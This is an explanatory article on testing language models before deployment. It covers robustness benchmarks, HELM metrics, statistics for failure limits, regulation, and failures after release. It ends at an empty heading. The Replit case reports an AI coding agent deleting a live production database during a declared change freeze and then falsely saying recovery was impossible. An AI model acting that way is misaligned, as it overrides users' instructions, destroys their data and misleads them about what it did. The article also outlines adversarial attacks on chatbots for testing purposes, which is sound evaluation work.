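# Testing language models for deployment: reliability under varied, hostile and stressful conditions

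## What deployment changes about testing a language model

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies and public bodies now build customer assistants, search tools and coding agents on such models, and someone has to judge before release whether the product will work. Testing usually starts with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. The tester puts each question to the model, normally once, marks each answer right or wrong, and reports the percentage that are right. A model that answers 930 of 1,000 questions correctly has an accuracy of 93%.

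An average test score is easy to produce and compare across models, but it describes one set of questions, in one wording, on one occasion. Real use changes all three. Customers ask the same thing again and expect the same answer. They misspell words, leave out important details, or write in another language. Over time they ask about new topics, and a few try to make the product misbehave. Servers slow down and databases time out. The average also ignores how much harm each error does, so a wrong opening time lowers the score as much as a wrongly approved refund.

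The supplier's assistant is an invented example of an electricity supplier's support chatbot. It answers from company documents, can propose refunds, and handles 20,000 conversations a day. If 95% of them go well, 1,000 a day do not, and the success rate doesn't show whether those customers got a clumsy sentence or a wrong bill. A mean success rate also cannot distinguish a product that fails on a known group of tasks from one that fails at random, as *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out.

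### The model is one part of the system

A benchmark normally tests a model by itself, but customers use a system that also includes the operator's instructions, the documents the model draws on, the tools it can use and the servers it runs on. Two companies can therefore build on the same model and get very different failure rates. An operator can also break a working product without changing the model. If an electricity supplier raises its prices on Monday and its assistant's document store still holds last week's tariff sheet, the assistant will quote the old price. The model's published score won't reflect this error, because it covers only one component of the system.

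### Shift, perturbation and attack

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system was built or tested on and those it receives in use. Suppose the supplier tested its assistant on questions from the summer. If a cold spell in January then brings thousands of messages about emergency credit on prepayment meters, the test questions no longer resemble what customers are asking.

A perturbation is a change that a tester makes on purpose, to an input or to the conditions, to see what happens, such as typing "refnud" for "refund" or making a database call fail. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) built a general testing method largely from such changes. They objected that researchers usually measured accuracy on examples held back from the same collection that supplied the training data. Those examples share the collection's biases, so the score tends to overstate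 the model's performance. A single number also makes it hard to see where the model fails.

Their method, CheckList, borrows from software engineering. The tester treats the model as a black box, lists the abilities the task needs (handling negation, names, the order of events, typing errors) and writes tests for each ability. CheckList has three kinds of test:

- A minimum functionality test is a batch of simple cases with known answers, often generated from a template.
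- An invariance test changes something irrelevant and expects the output to stay the same.
- A directional expectation test changes something relevant and expects the output to move a certain way. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet about an airline should not make a program rate the tweet as more positive.

Invariance and directional tests need no answer key, only pairs of inputs, so a team can run them on raw customer messages.

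Ribeiro and colleagues used CheckList, their method for testing language models, on commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. Swapping two neighbouring letters changed the classification in 5.6% to 10.4% of cases, and swapping one place name for another changed it in 7% to 20.8%. On sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", all three services failed at least 90% of the time. When the team behind one commercial sentiment model used CheckList, it found new bugs in a model it had already tested extensively.

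All those failure rates are averages, and the same average can conceal very different worst-case scores. A worst-case score counts a question as right only if the assistant answers every version of it correctly. Suppose a tester puts 100 questions to the supplier's assistant in five wordings each, and 25 of the 500 answers are wrong, so average accuracy is 95%. The worst-case score is also 95% if the errors all fall on the same five questions, but it drops to 75% if 25 different questions each fail in one wording.

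Which of the two scores matters depends on who picks the wording. Ordinary customers vary their language without meaning any harm, and the average score over a realistic mix of wordings is a decent guide to the performance they will get. Somebody who wants an undeserved refund tries one wording after another, keeps the one that works and perhaps posts it online. The Markup, in *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2024), mentions practical jokers who found in December 2023 that they could trick a car dealership's chatbot into selling vehicles for a dollar. A tester can use past messages to estimate how common a typing error will be, but not how common an attack will be, because attackers repeat whatever succeeds. Ordinary variation and attacks therefore need separate tests and scores.

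In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) assembled a standard set of attacks called AdvGLUE. They applied 14 attack methods to five tasks from GLUE, a popular benchmark of language understanding. Some methods misspelled the words that mattered most to a model's answer or replaced them with synonyms. Others rearranged the sentence or added distractions such as random web addresses. For the automatic word-level attacks, they searched for changes that fooled one of three stand-in models and kept those that also fooled the other two. ELECTRA, a strong model of the time, averaged 93.16 on the ordinary questions and 41.69 on the attacked ones.

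That drop of more than 51 points approximates the worst case, not what ordinary users would see, since the researchers selected many of the examples because they caused errors. Automatically generated attack sets also need a human check. In this project, around 90% of the generated examples were bad tests, because the change had altered the meaning or misled human readers as well. A tester who skips the check will blame the model for "errors" on questions that no longer have the original answer.

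CheckList in 2020 and AdvGLUE in 2021 each tested an aspect of performance that accuracy alone does not measure, and from 2022 platforms such as HELM began to report several qualities of a model side by side. Some of the early tests remained hard for later models, while others did not. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, trained 19 models to recognise duplicate questions. All scored above 89% on the standard test, but accuracy on the CheckList tests went as low as 51%. However, 14 published tests of distribution shift were no longer hard. On each, at least one model scored above 90% on familiar data and lost no more than three points on the shifted data. The researchers also concluded that the field had exaggerated the success of its attacks. Those models are small and old by the standards of 2026, so their scores are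 mainly of historical interest, but the methods are still in use. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), a study of compressed language models, measures robustness as the drop in accuracy between the clean and attacked inputs of AdvGLUE++, a successor to AdvGLUE.

### Three failures after release

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt flew and applied, and the airline refused. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Civil Resolution Tribunal member Christopher Rivers rejected the argument that Air Canada was not liable for its chatbot's information. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including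 C$650.88 in damages. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, so the link to the correct policy did not help the airline.

The chatbot in this case was almost certainly not a language model, though people often retell the case as a language model inventing a policy. An Air Canada spokesperson said that the company developed the chatbot before generative AI became available, according to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, and the tribunal heard no evidence about how it worked. It was a very basic failure of testing. A minimum functionality test, in which a tester writes one question for each rule on the policy page ("I have already flown, can I still claim?") and compares the answer with the page, would have caught it.

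New York City's chatbot ran on a modern language model through Microsoft's Azure AI services. The city launched it in autumn 2023 to answer business owners' questions from more than 2,000 official web pages. Five months later, reporters from The Markup asked it some basic questions. According to its answers, employers could take workers' tips, restaurants could refuse cash and landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. The answer on tips was wrong, and city law forbids refusing cash and, in all but a few small buildings, turning away voucher holders. The city responded with a more prominent warning against using the replies as legal or professional advice. *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reports that the chatbot answered yes when The Markup asked whether it was suitable for professional business advice. Mayor Eric Adams defended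 leaving it online while users found the faults, saying "Anyone that knows technology knows this is how it's done" (Offenhartz, *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*, 2024).

Nearly two years later the faults were still there. For the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), auditors asked about business trash disposal and got a refusal, then got a detailed answer when they repeated the question word for word. A question about summer camps "for kid 5 year old" produced nothing useful until it was reworded as "for 5 year old kid". Changing "NYC" to "nyc" also led to different results. On one set of questions, the slowest tenth of replies took at least 12.4 to 16.2 seconds. The city standard was five seconds, although the technology office maintained that a 50-second limit applied.

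The office also claimed accuracy above 95%, but the auditors objected that its denominator was smaller than the number of questions users had asked. With all questions counted, accuracy in August 2025 was between 84.8% and 92.7%. User ratings are weaker evidence than either side suggested. Of 70 ratings over two months, 50 were negative, but users had asked more than 2,200 questions, and annoyed users may well be more likely to leave a rating. The office preferred to divide the negative ratings by all responses, which counts everyone who left no rating as satisfied.

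Different tests would have exposed different faults. Repeating a question would have shown that the trash answers were unstable. It would have been a poor way to find the voucher error, because ten Markup staff members asked the same question and all got the same wrong answer. Finding that error required a set of legal questions with answers from people who know the law. A timing test would have found the delays, and invariance tests on capital letters and word order would have found the remaining faults. When the auditors looked for evidence of earlier testing, the office supplied a one-page summary of a test from 2023. The city took the chatbot down by 4 February 2026, shortly after a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had called it "functionally unusable", according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

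An agent, meaning a model that acts through tools, can do damage without giving anyone bad advice. Replit sells one that writes and runs software from plain-language requests. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with it when the agent deleted the production database. The database held live records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and, by SaaStr's account, had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. The agent then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible, but Lemkin got the data back. The app was only a demonstration, but the data were real and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work, according to heise's *Artificial intelligence*.

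Much of the coverage focused on the agent's explanation that it had "panicked" when the database appeared empty. That explanation is generated text, like the false statement about recovery, so it is weak evidence of the cause. It is better established that Replit used one database for preview, testing and production, and that the agent had direct access to it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" in a post that NDTV reproduced, and announced the automatic separation of development and production databases. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database. This change to the system would protect live data even if the model behaved exactly as before.

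A coding benchmark that grades finished programs would have missed all this. The useful test is a rehearsal on a copy of the whole system, in which testers declare a freeze, make the database queries return nothing, and check whether any destructive command can reach the data marked as live. The rehearsal should include restoring a backup without asking the agent whether one exists, because Lemkin nearly lost the data when the agent answered that question falsely.

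## Turning the intended use into a test plan

A simple test would have exposed each of those failures if someone had thought of it before release. Writing a test plan forces a team to think of such tests early. The team describes who will use the system and for what, lists the ways it could fail, decides how much of each failure it can tolerate, and only then chooses tests.

Users of the supplier's assistant include account holders, tenants who have just moved in, people in debt, carers writing for someone else and some fraudsters. They want to understand a bill, compare tariffs, get money back or reach a person. The operating conditions include phone keyboards, an evening peak, storms that bring thousands of messages in an hour, and a document store that staff update whenever prices change. An entry on these lists is useful if it leads to a test. For example, the entry for new tenants leads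 to a test in which someone without an account number asks about a bill.

### Ranking failures and setting limits

The team then lists possible failures and ranks them by severity, which depends on how much harm an error does and whether anyone can undo it. A clumsy sentence ranks low even if it is common. For a support assistant, errors about money should rank high because they are both costly and frequent. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes an analysis of transcripts from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, which found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models. A language model checked the transcripts, so the exact counts may be off.

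Each failure then gets a tolerated rate. The supplier might choose these limits:

| Failure | Limit, per conversation | At 20,000 conversations a day | Tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses an electrical hazard, such as a burning smell from the meter | 1 in 100,000 | 1 every 5 days | 300,000 |
| Promises a refund the customer has no right to | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 3,000 |
| Quotes a wrong price | 1 in 200 | 100 | 600 |
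| Fails to answer a question that the documents cover | 1 in 20 | 1,000 | 60 |

These limits are decisions about how much harm is acceptable, so testing cannot determine them. If a wrongly promised refund costs €40 on average, 20 a day would cost about €290,000 a year. The supplier can compare that cost with the money the assistant saves, and the assistant's error rate with that of its call-centre staff.

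Limits can be looser where a person checks the output. Suppose staff must approve every refund and they catch nine out of ten wrong proposals. The assistant can make ten wrong proposals per 1,000 conversations and only one will get through, so 300 tests with no wrong proposals are enough, instead of 3,000. If staff catch only half, the assistant can make only two per 1,000, and the supplier needs 1,500 such tests. Princeton University researchers similarly say that an agent with 90% accuracy may be suitable for work that a person reviews but inadequate for work it does alone.

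This argument depends on the catch rate, which the supplier should measure by slipping known wrong proposals into the queue. Staff who have just approved 200 correct proposals may not read the next one closely. Staff also have to check a proposal before it can do harm, which they can't do if the assistant has already told the customer "you will get €40 back". The refund limit therefore has to apply to what the assistant writes to customers as well as to what the supplier pays out.

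### How many tests a limit needs

Suppose the assistant wrongly promises a refund in a fraction p of conversations. The probability that n independent test conversations contain no such promise is (1 − p)^n. The tester sets this equal to 0.05 and solves for p. For small p, the natural logarithm of (1 − p)^n is about −np, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so p is about 3/n.

After n tests with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were any higher, a run of n tests without a failure would happen less than one time in 20. The supplier needs about 3,000 clean tests to lower the bound to one in 1,000. A demonstration with 50 perfect conversations only rules out failure rates above 6%, which would be 1,200 failed conversations a day out of 20,000.

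A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. After 3,000 tests with one failure, the supplier can rule out only rates above 1.6 per 1,000, which is 32 wrong promises a day. The tests therefore haven't shown that the assistant meets its limit, even though the observed rate of one in 3,000 is well below it. The supplier would have needed about 4,750 tests to show this with one failure, and about 6,300 with two.

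Good systems often fail such a test. An assistant that makes the error once in 2,000 conversations has half the error rate the limit allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 tests without a failure. A team that expects to be near its limit should plan a larger test from the start, one that permits a stated number of failures.

Most companies can't run 300,000 tests for electrical hazards, but the supplier can test hazard reports separately. If hazard reports make up one conversation in 1,000, a limit of one miss per 100,000 conversations is the same as one miss per 100 hazard reports, and 300 tests on realistic hazard reports without a miss would support it. The supplier could also stop relying on the model for these reports and show the emergency number at the top of every chat.

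### Near-duplicates and error bars

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about another. Suppose the supplier writes 300 refund situations and rewords each one ten times. If the assistant always handles the ten wordings of a situation alike, the 3,000 tests count as only 300 independent tests, and the bound is 1%, or 200 wrong promises a day.

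Most cases fall between full independence and full duplication. If n tests come in groups of m related tests, the effective number of tests is roughly n / (1 + (m − 1)r), where r is the correlation between results in the same group. With ten wordings and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 tests count as about 545, and the bound is 110 wrong promises a day. Repeating identical questions has the same weakness, because it adds no new situations. It does show whether the assistant is consistent, which pass^k measures as the probability that all k attempts succeed.

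When a model passes some tests and fails others, the team should report the standard error of its success rate. This is roughly how far the score would typically move if the team drew a fresh set of tests of the same size. For a success rate p on n independent tests, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, and the score plus or minus about two standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (Manik and Wang, 2026) compared seven open models. The best result on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, was 69.8% on 500 questions, which has a margin of about four points either way. With 238 questions, the size of the paper's smaller test, the margin would be nearly six points.

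Related tests need a clustered standard error. The tester averages the results within each group, then calculates the standard error from those averages. In the earlier example of 100 questions in five wordings each, 25 of the 500 answers were wrong, and the ordinary formula gives a standard error of 1.0 point. If all the errors fall on the same five questions, the clustered standard error is 2.2 points, so the ordinary formula makes the score look more than twice as precise as it is. If 25 different questions each fail once, the clustered figure is 0.9 points, and the ordinary formula doesn't overstate the precision.

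The right error bar also depends on the claim. A model's score on 500 fixed questions varies only because its answers may change from run to run, but a claim about all similar questions must also account for chance in which 500 the tester picked. The US standards institute NIST calls accuracy on all similar questions "generalized accuracy" in its report AI 800-3 (2026), and uses a regression model to estimate it for 22 models. A company preparing a release nearly always needs to estimate generalized accuracy, because its customers will ask questions that weren't in the test.

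### Where test cases come from

Past conversations show what customers write, and a random sample of them is the best basis for a rate such as "one in 1,000 conversations". But the logs come from the old service. If customers learned that the previous chatbot could not handle refunds and phoned instead, its logs will contain few refund questions, and the new assistant will get many more. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes such feedback loops, in which a model's outputs change the data it later receives. Logs also lack correct answers to grade against, and they contain few examples of the rare failures at the top of the severity list.

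Billing staff and lawyers can write those missing cases, but their questions tend to be complete and correctly spelled, and often mention the relevant rule, which a confused customer would not know. If they deliberately write hard cases, the failure rate applies only to hard cases, so the supplier cannot multiply it by 20,000 to estimate the daily number of failures. Experts also make mistakes in the answers. Some of τ-bench's answer keys were wrong, so agents that were confident and right looked overconfident. When the Princeton University researchers removed the known errors, nearly all the scores for how well agents predict their own success improved.

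A language model can generate thousands of test cases in an afternoon. Many will be near-duplicates, so the number of distinct cases may be far smaller. The simulated customers are also likely to be more articulate than real ones. If the assistant runs on the same model, the generated cases may never include the phrasings that the assistant misunderstands. People have to read at least a sample of the cases, as with the generated attacks in AdvGLUE.

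A team can also introduce errors while preparing the data. Manik and Wang found that the correct answer was option A for all 500 selected questions in their prepared version of TruthfulQA. A program that always chose A would have scored 100%. After they shuffled the options, the same program scored 23.8%.

A tester can look for such faults by running a deliberately useless program through the tests. An assistant that refuses every refund would pass all 3,000 tests for wrongly promised refunds. The supplier therefore needs a second limit, on wrongly refused refunds, and enough test customers who are owed refunds.

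### Fixing the pass marks in advance

Before anyone sees a result, the team should write down what counts as a failure, how many tests it will run, how many failures it will accept and which denominator it will use to calculate the failure rate. New York's technology office and the city's auditors were still arguing about the denominator two years after launch.

Changing the rules midway also raises the chance of approving an assistant that fails too often. An assistant whose true failure rate is just above the limit of one in 1,000 has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a failure. If the team responds to a single failure by running 1,750 more tests, and approves the assistant if those are clean, its chance of approval rises to about 7.6%. Trying many versions raises the chance much further. If the team tests 20 sets of instructions, all just over the limit and with independent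 results, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The team should therefore develop the assistant on one set of cases and keep another for the final decision. If the assistant fails and the team repairs it, the next decision needs new cases, because the repair may work only for the cases that prompted it.

### What the official texts ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in systems the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, such systems must reach an "appropriate level" of all three and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must state the accuracy levels and the metrics behind them. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and must withstand outsiders who tamper with training data or craft inputs to cause mistakes. The article prescribes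 no failure rate or test, and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. A company therefore still has to set and defend its own limits.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in regulated products under Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by its date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. Only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline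 its research service keeps updated.

The supplier's assistant probably falls outside Article 15 of the European Commission's *AI Act*, which applies to high-risk systems. High-risk uses include safety components of critical infrastructure and some systems that control access to essential services. Under the 2026 amendment, user assistance alone is not a safety function. Article 15 could apply if the supplier let the assistant judge customers' creditworthiness or cut off their electricity.

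In the United States, NIST's guidance is voluntary. In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations, and took comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three parts: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The practices include checking the evaluation for bugs, quantifying uncertainty and qualifying claims. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective.

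The Princeton University researchers objected that current benchmark evaluations measure little besides capability. They asked NIST to make reliability a separate objective, with repeated runs, deliberate perturbations, a check on stated confidence, and reports of how severe the failures are. Across 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs, they found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only slightly. They call the findings preliminary, and newer models may behave differently. The draft is broader than their criticism suggests, since it discusses repeated trials and names worst-case measurement as an emerging practice. But the objection is sound for a company about to release a product. A capability benchmark contains none of the supplier's refund rules, so even a perfect score would not show whether the assistant meets the refund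 limit.

There is less guidance on building a test for one's own product. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover adversarial testing, agents or the design of new evaluations. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) does offer a draft four-stage method for building an assessment from an organisation's own objectives. Corporate Compliance Insights highlights the draft's discussion of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure can stop being a good one once people make it a target. For example, a supplier that tunes its assistant against the same 3,000 refund cases for a year will probably pass them all eventually, whether or not the assistant makes fewer wrong promises to customers.

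## Choosing a model with multi-metric platforms such as HELM

Once the supplier has written down its limits, it needs a model to build on. Dozens are on sale, and testing each on 3,000 refund conversations would take months, so most teams start from results that others have published. HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), was the most thorough early attempt to test many models in many ways. Its leaderboards no longer take new results, but its definitions are still useful for learning to read any leaderboard.

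### Scenarios, models and prompts

Before HELM, developers tested their models on different datasets under different conditions. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, pooled the published results and found that the average model had been tested on only 17.9% of the scenarios they considered central.

A scenario is a use case, which HELM describes by its task, domain and language. The domain covers the kind of text, who wrote it or whom it is about, and when it was written. One of HELM's examples is answering questions (the task) about doctors' present-day clinical notes (the domain) in English. The supplier's scenario would be answering questions about household energy bills, from customers typing on phones in 2026, in English. In practice, a scenario is a list of test items, each with an input and one or more reference answers.

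Liang and colleagues chose 16 core scenarios for HELM. Nine involve answering questions, two finding relevant passages and two summarising news. The other three involve classifying film reviews as positive or negative, detecting toxic comments, and a mix of other text classification tasks. All 16 are in English. None is a conversation, which is a large omission for anyone buying a model for a chatbot.

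HELM combines 16 scenarios with seven metrics and measures 98 of the 112 possible pairs. Eight of the 14 unmeasured pairs involve bias and toxicity on multiple-choice questions, where the model writes no text to inspect. The other six involve calibration, robustness and fairness on news summaries. For instance, it is hard to say how the correct summary should change when someone alters the article. Another 26 scenarios isolate particular skills and risks, such as reasoning, copying copyrighted text and writing disinformation.

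The researchers tested 30 models from 12 organisations with the same prompts. A typical prompt contained up to five solved examples followed by the test question (few-shot prompting). They ran the tests with three random sets of examples and used at most 1,000 test items per scenario. This took 17.4 million queries, $38,001 in fees for the commercial models and about 19,500 hours of GPU time for the open ones. On average, the models had been tested on 17.9% of the core scenarios before the study and 96.0% after it.

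Identical prompts make a comparison repeatable, but they can still favour one model over another. "Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" compared several ways of presenting the answer options in OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. With each option in a separate prompt, and a correction for how probable the option was by itself, Meta's OPT scored 58.6% and an early Anthropic model 55.8%. With all the options listed in one prompt, OPT fell to 30.9% and the Anthropic model rose to 69.6%. Both formats are reasonable, so a company that plans to use its own prompt format should disregard small leads on a leaderboard.

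### The seven metrics

- Accuracy is the average correctness of the answers. For multiple-choice questions the answer must match exactly, while for longer answers the score depends on how many words overlap with a reference.
- Calibration compares the model's confidence with how often it is right.
- Robustness is accuracy on the worst version of each item after small changes such as misspellings.
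- Fairness applies the same worst-case rule to changes of dialect, or of the race or gender of the people mentioned. Where the data identify social groups, the researchers also compared accuracy between them.
- Bias measures how unevenly the model's own text mentions different groups. If its answers contain five male words and two female ones, the score is 0.214, the distance between those shares and an even split. A second version counts only text that mentions, say, a particular occupation.
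- Toxicity is the share of outputs that Perspective API, an automatic classifier, rates as at least 50% likely to be toxic.
- Efficiency covers the energy and carbon cost of training, and the time the model takes to answer.

For calibration, the tester sorts the answers by the probability the model gave to each and divides them into ten bins of equal size. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

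ECE = Σ (nᵢ / n) × |pᵢ − aᵢ|

Here n is the number of answers, nᵢ the number in bin i, pᵢ the average confidence in that bin and aᵢ the share of its answers that are right. Suppose the supplier has a model sort 1,000 messages by topic, and uses two bins to keep the sum short. In the more confident half, the average confidence is 95% but only 85% of the answers are right. In the other half, the average confidence is 60% and 64% are right. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.07. Without the vertical bars, overconfidence in one bin would be partly offset by underconfidence in the other, and the result would be 0.03.

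A model's confidence can be unhelpful even when its ECE is low. If a model is 60% confident about every message and right about 60% of them, its ECE is zero, but the supplier could not use its confidence to decide which messages to pass to staff. Liang and colleagues therefore also reported accuracy on the 10% of items where the model was most confident. Both measures require the model's probabilities, which the researchers could not get in usable form for several of the 30 models.

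The formula for robustness is:

Robustness = (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ m(Tⱼ(xᵢ))

In this formula, xᵢ is a test item, Tⱼ(xᵢ) is one version of it, and m is the score of the model's answer to that version. The minimum is the score of the worst answer for each item, and the sum averages these minimums over all n items. Suppose the supplier asks "When will I get my refund?" in five versions: the original, one in capitals, one in lower case and two with typing errors. If the model answers four of the five correctly, its average on the item is 80%, but its robustness score is zero, the minimum of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0. The original is always one of the versions, so robustness can never exceed accuracy.

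This rule gets stricter as testers add versions. If a model had an independent 5% chance of failing each version, it would pass every version of 77% of items with five versions each, and 60% with ten. Real failures tend to cluster on the same items, so the score usually falls more slowly. Still, two robustness scores are comparable only if the testers used the same number and kind of changes.

HELM makes deliberately mild changes to its test inputs. It leaves out adversarial attacks, because searching for a damaging input takes many queries per item, and distribution shift, because testing it requires knowledge of the training data. Newer tests of wording also cover paraphrases and other languages.

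For two scenarios, HELM also includes small hand edits that reverse the correct answer. GLM-130B, from Tsinghua University, lost only 1.7 points on film reviews with typing errors and similar changes. When hand edits reversed the verdict of the reviews, its score fell from 95.6% to 86.9%. A model can therefore handle misspellings well and still miss a word that changes the meaning, such as the "not" in "I have not received my refund".

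### What the 2022 results showed

The 30 models are obsolete, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Accuracy, robustness and fairness were strongly correlated across them, but part of that correlation comes from how robustness is scored. A model that gets the original item wrong also scores zero on it for robustness, so an inaccurate model cannot score as robust. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem that a buyer can look at accuracy alone.

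There were also large exceptions. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia with 530 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), had the third-highest accuracy on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts. Its score fell from 72.6% to 38.9% when the researchers perturbed the questions. Calibration had no consistent relationship with accuracy. More accurate models were better calibrated on OpenBookQA but worse calibrated on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

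The scenario closest to the supplier's needs was probably RAFT, a collection of 11 real-world text classification tasks, including one that assigns bank customers' questions to 77 categories. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was the most accurate model overall and won more than 90% of its comparisons with other models, but it scored only 66.7% on RAFT, against 85.8% for GLM-130B. Part of the gap came from one task, screening research papers, on which text-davinci-002 did very badly. A bank that cared only about customers' questions would have had to look at the score for the banking task, not just the overall ranking or the RAFT average.

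### Runtime and the delay a user feels

Liang and colleagues decided not to compare models by the delay a customer notices between pressing "send" and reading the answer, because it depends on much besides the model. Providers use different chips and software, and a request may wait in a queue behind other people's.

They reported two adjusted times instead. The denoised runtime is an estimate for the provider's own equipment with the variation from queues and competing traffic removed. The idealized runtime is an estimate for the same chips and software for every model, which was possible only for models whose design was public. Both rest on a simple formula:

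time = F(prompt length) + g × output length

F is the time the model takes to process the prompt, and g is the time it takes to write each token (a word or piece of a word). If F is 0.3 seconds and g is 0.02 seconds, a one-token answer takes 0.32 seconds and a 200-token explanation of a bill takes 4.3 seconds. Many HELM scenarios needed only about one token of output, so their runtimes are a poor guide to how long a chatbot's reply will take.

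The user's wait also depends on how the system calls the model. Text-davinci-002 needed about 0.21 seconds to judge whether one passage answered a query. If a search tool checked 30 passages one after another, the user would wait over six seconds, but checking them in parallel could bring the wait close to 0.21 seconds. The denoised runtime is also a best case because it excludes time spent in a queue, which may be most of the delay when a storm brings the supplier thousands of messages in an hour. Modern latency tests therefore time whole requests, including the slowest, under realistic load.

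### Ranking by mean win rate

Seven metrics on 16 scenarios produce too many numbers for most readers, and Liang and colleagues doubted that any single way of combining them would suit everybody. They instead summarised each metric separately, using what later became known as the mean win rate. This is the share of other models that a given model beats on a scenario, averaged over all scenarios. A model that is best on every scenario scores 1, and a model that beats a random opponent on a random scenario half the time scores 0.5.

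The result depends on which opponents are present. Suppose the supplier compares models A and B on three invented scenarios, then adds C and D:

| Accuracy (%) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing questions | 91 | 90 | 70 | 68 |
| Tariff questions | 88 | 87 | 72 | 71 |
| Complaint summaries | 60 | 85 | 80 | 75 |
| Mean win rate, A and B only | 67 | 33 | | |
| Mean win rate, all four | 67 | 78 | 44 | 11 |

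When the table contains only A and B, A ranks first because it wins two of the three scenarios. Adding C and D puts B ahead, even though A's and B's answers haven't changed, because B beats both new models on complaint summaries and A beats neither. The method also ignores margins, so each of A's one-point leads counts as much as B's 25-point lead.

Averaging the scores avoids both faults. B's mean score is 87.3 and A's is 79.7, regardless of which other models are in the table. CRFM ranked models by mean score on the HELM Long Context and HELM Arabic leaderboards (Stanford CRFM, 2025).

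A mean score instead gives too much weight to scenarios where scores vary widely. On HELM Long Context, scores for questions that combine facts from several passages ranged from 0.35 to 0.70. Scores for summarising novels ranged only from 0.11 to 0.176, so they hardly affected the ranking. Meta's Llama 4 Scout had the best summarisation score but came eighth overall. A company that wants summaries should sort by the summarisation column instead of using the overall ranking.

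### What the later versions kept

HELM grew into a family of leaderboards, most of them narrower than the original. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) is a lightweight test of general capabilities that has ten scenarios and adds medicine, law and translation. The main score for each scenario measures correct answers or similarity to a reference, not robustness. HELM Capabilities is a later test of general ability, and MedHELM covers medical tasks.

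*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) moved risks to a separate leaderboard and tested 24 models on five benchmarks covering violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. This separation gave up one of HELM's main ideas from 2022, measuring harms and accuracy on the same tasks.

HELM Long Context, from September 2025, tests models on very long inputs, and HELM Arabic, from December 2025, combines seven Arabic benchmarks. Neither reports a robustness metric. The software's documentation, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, does include *The Mighty ToRR*, a benchmark of table reasoning and robustness. But a buyer can't assume that a leaderboard with HELM in its name measures how models handle typing errors.

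HELM Long Context used 100 items per task, so a score of 88% has a margin of error of more than six points either way. GPT-4.1's lead of 88% to 85% over Gemini 2.0 Flash on one task could easily be chance. HELM Arabic was a joint project with the company Arabic.AI, whose own model came first. CRFM published every request and response, so outsiders can check the result, but the connection is still relevant to a buyer. The testers also switched off "thinking", in which a model works through a problem before answering, and excluded models that couldn't switch it off. The models may rank differently for a customer who leaves it on.

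### When the model has seen the test

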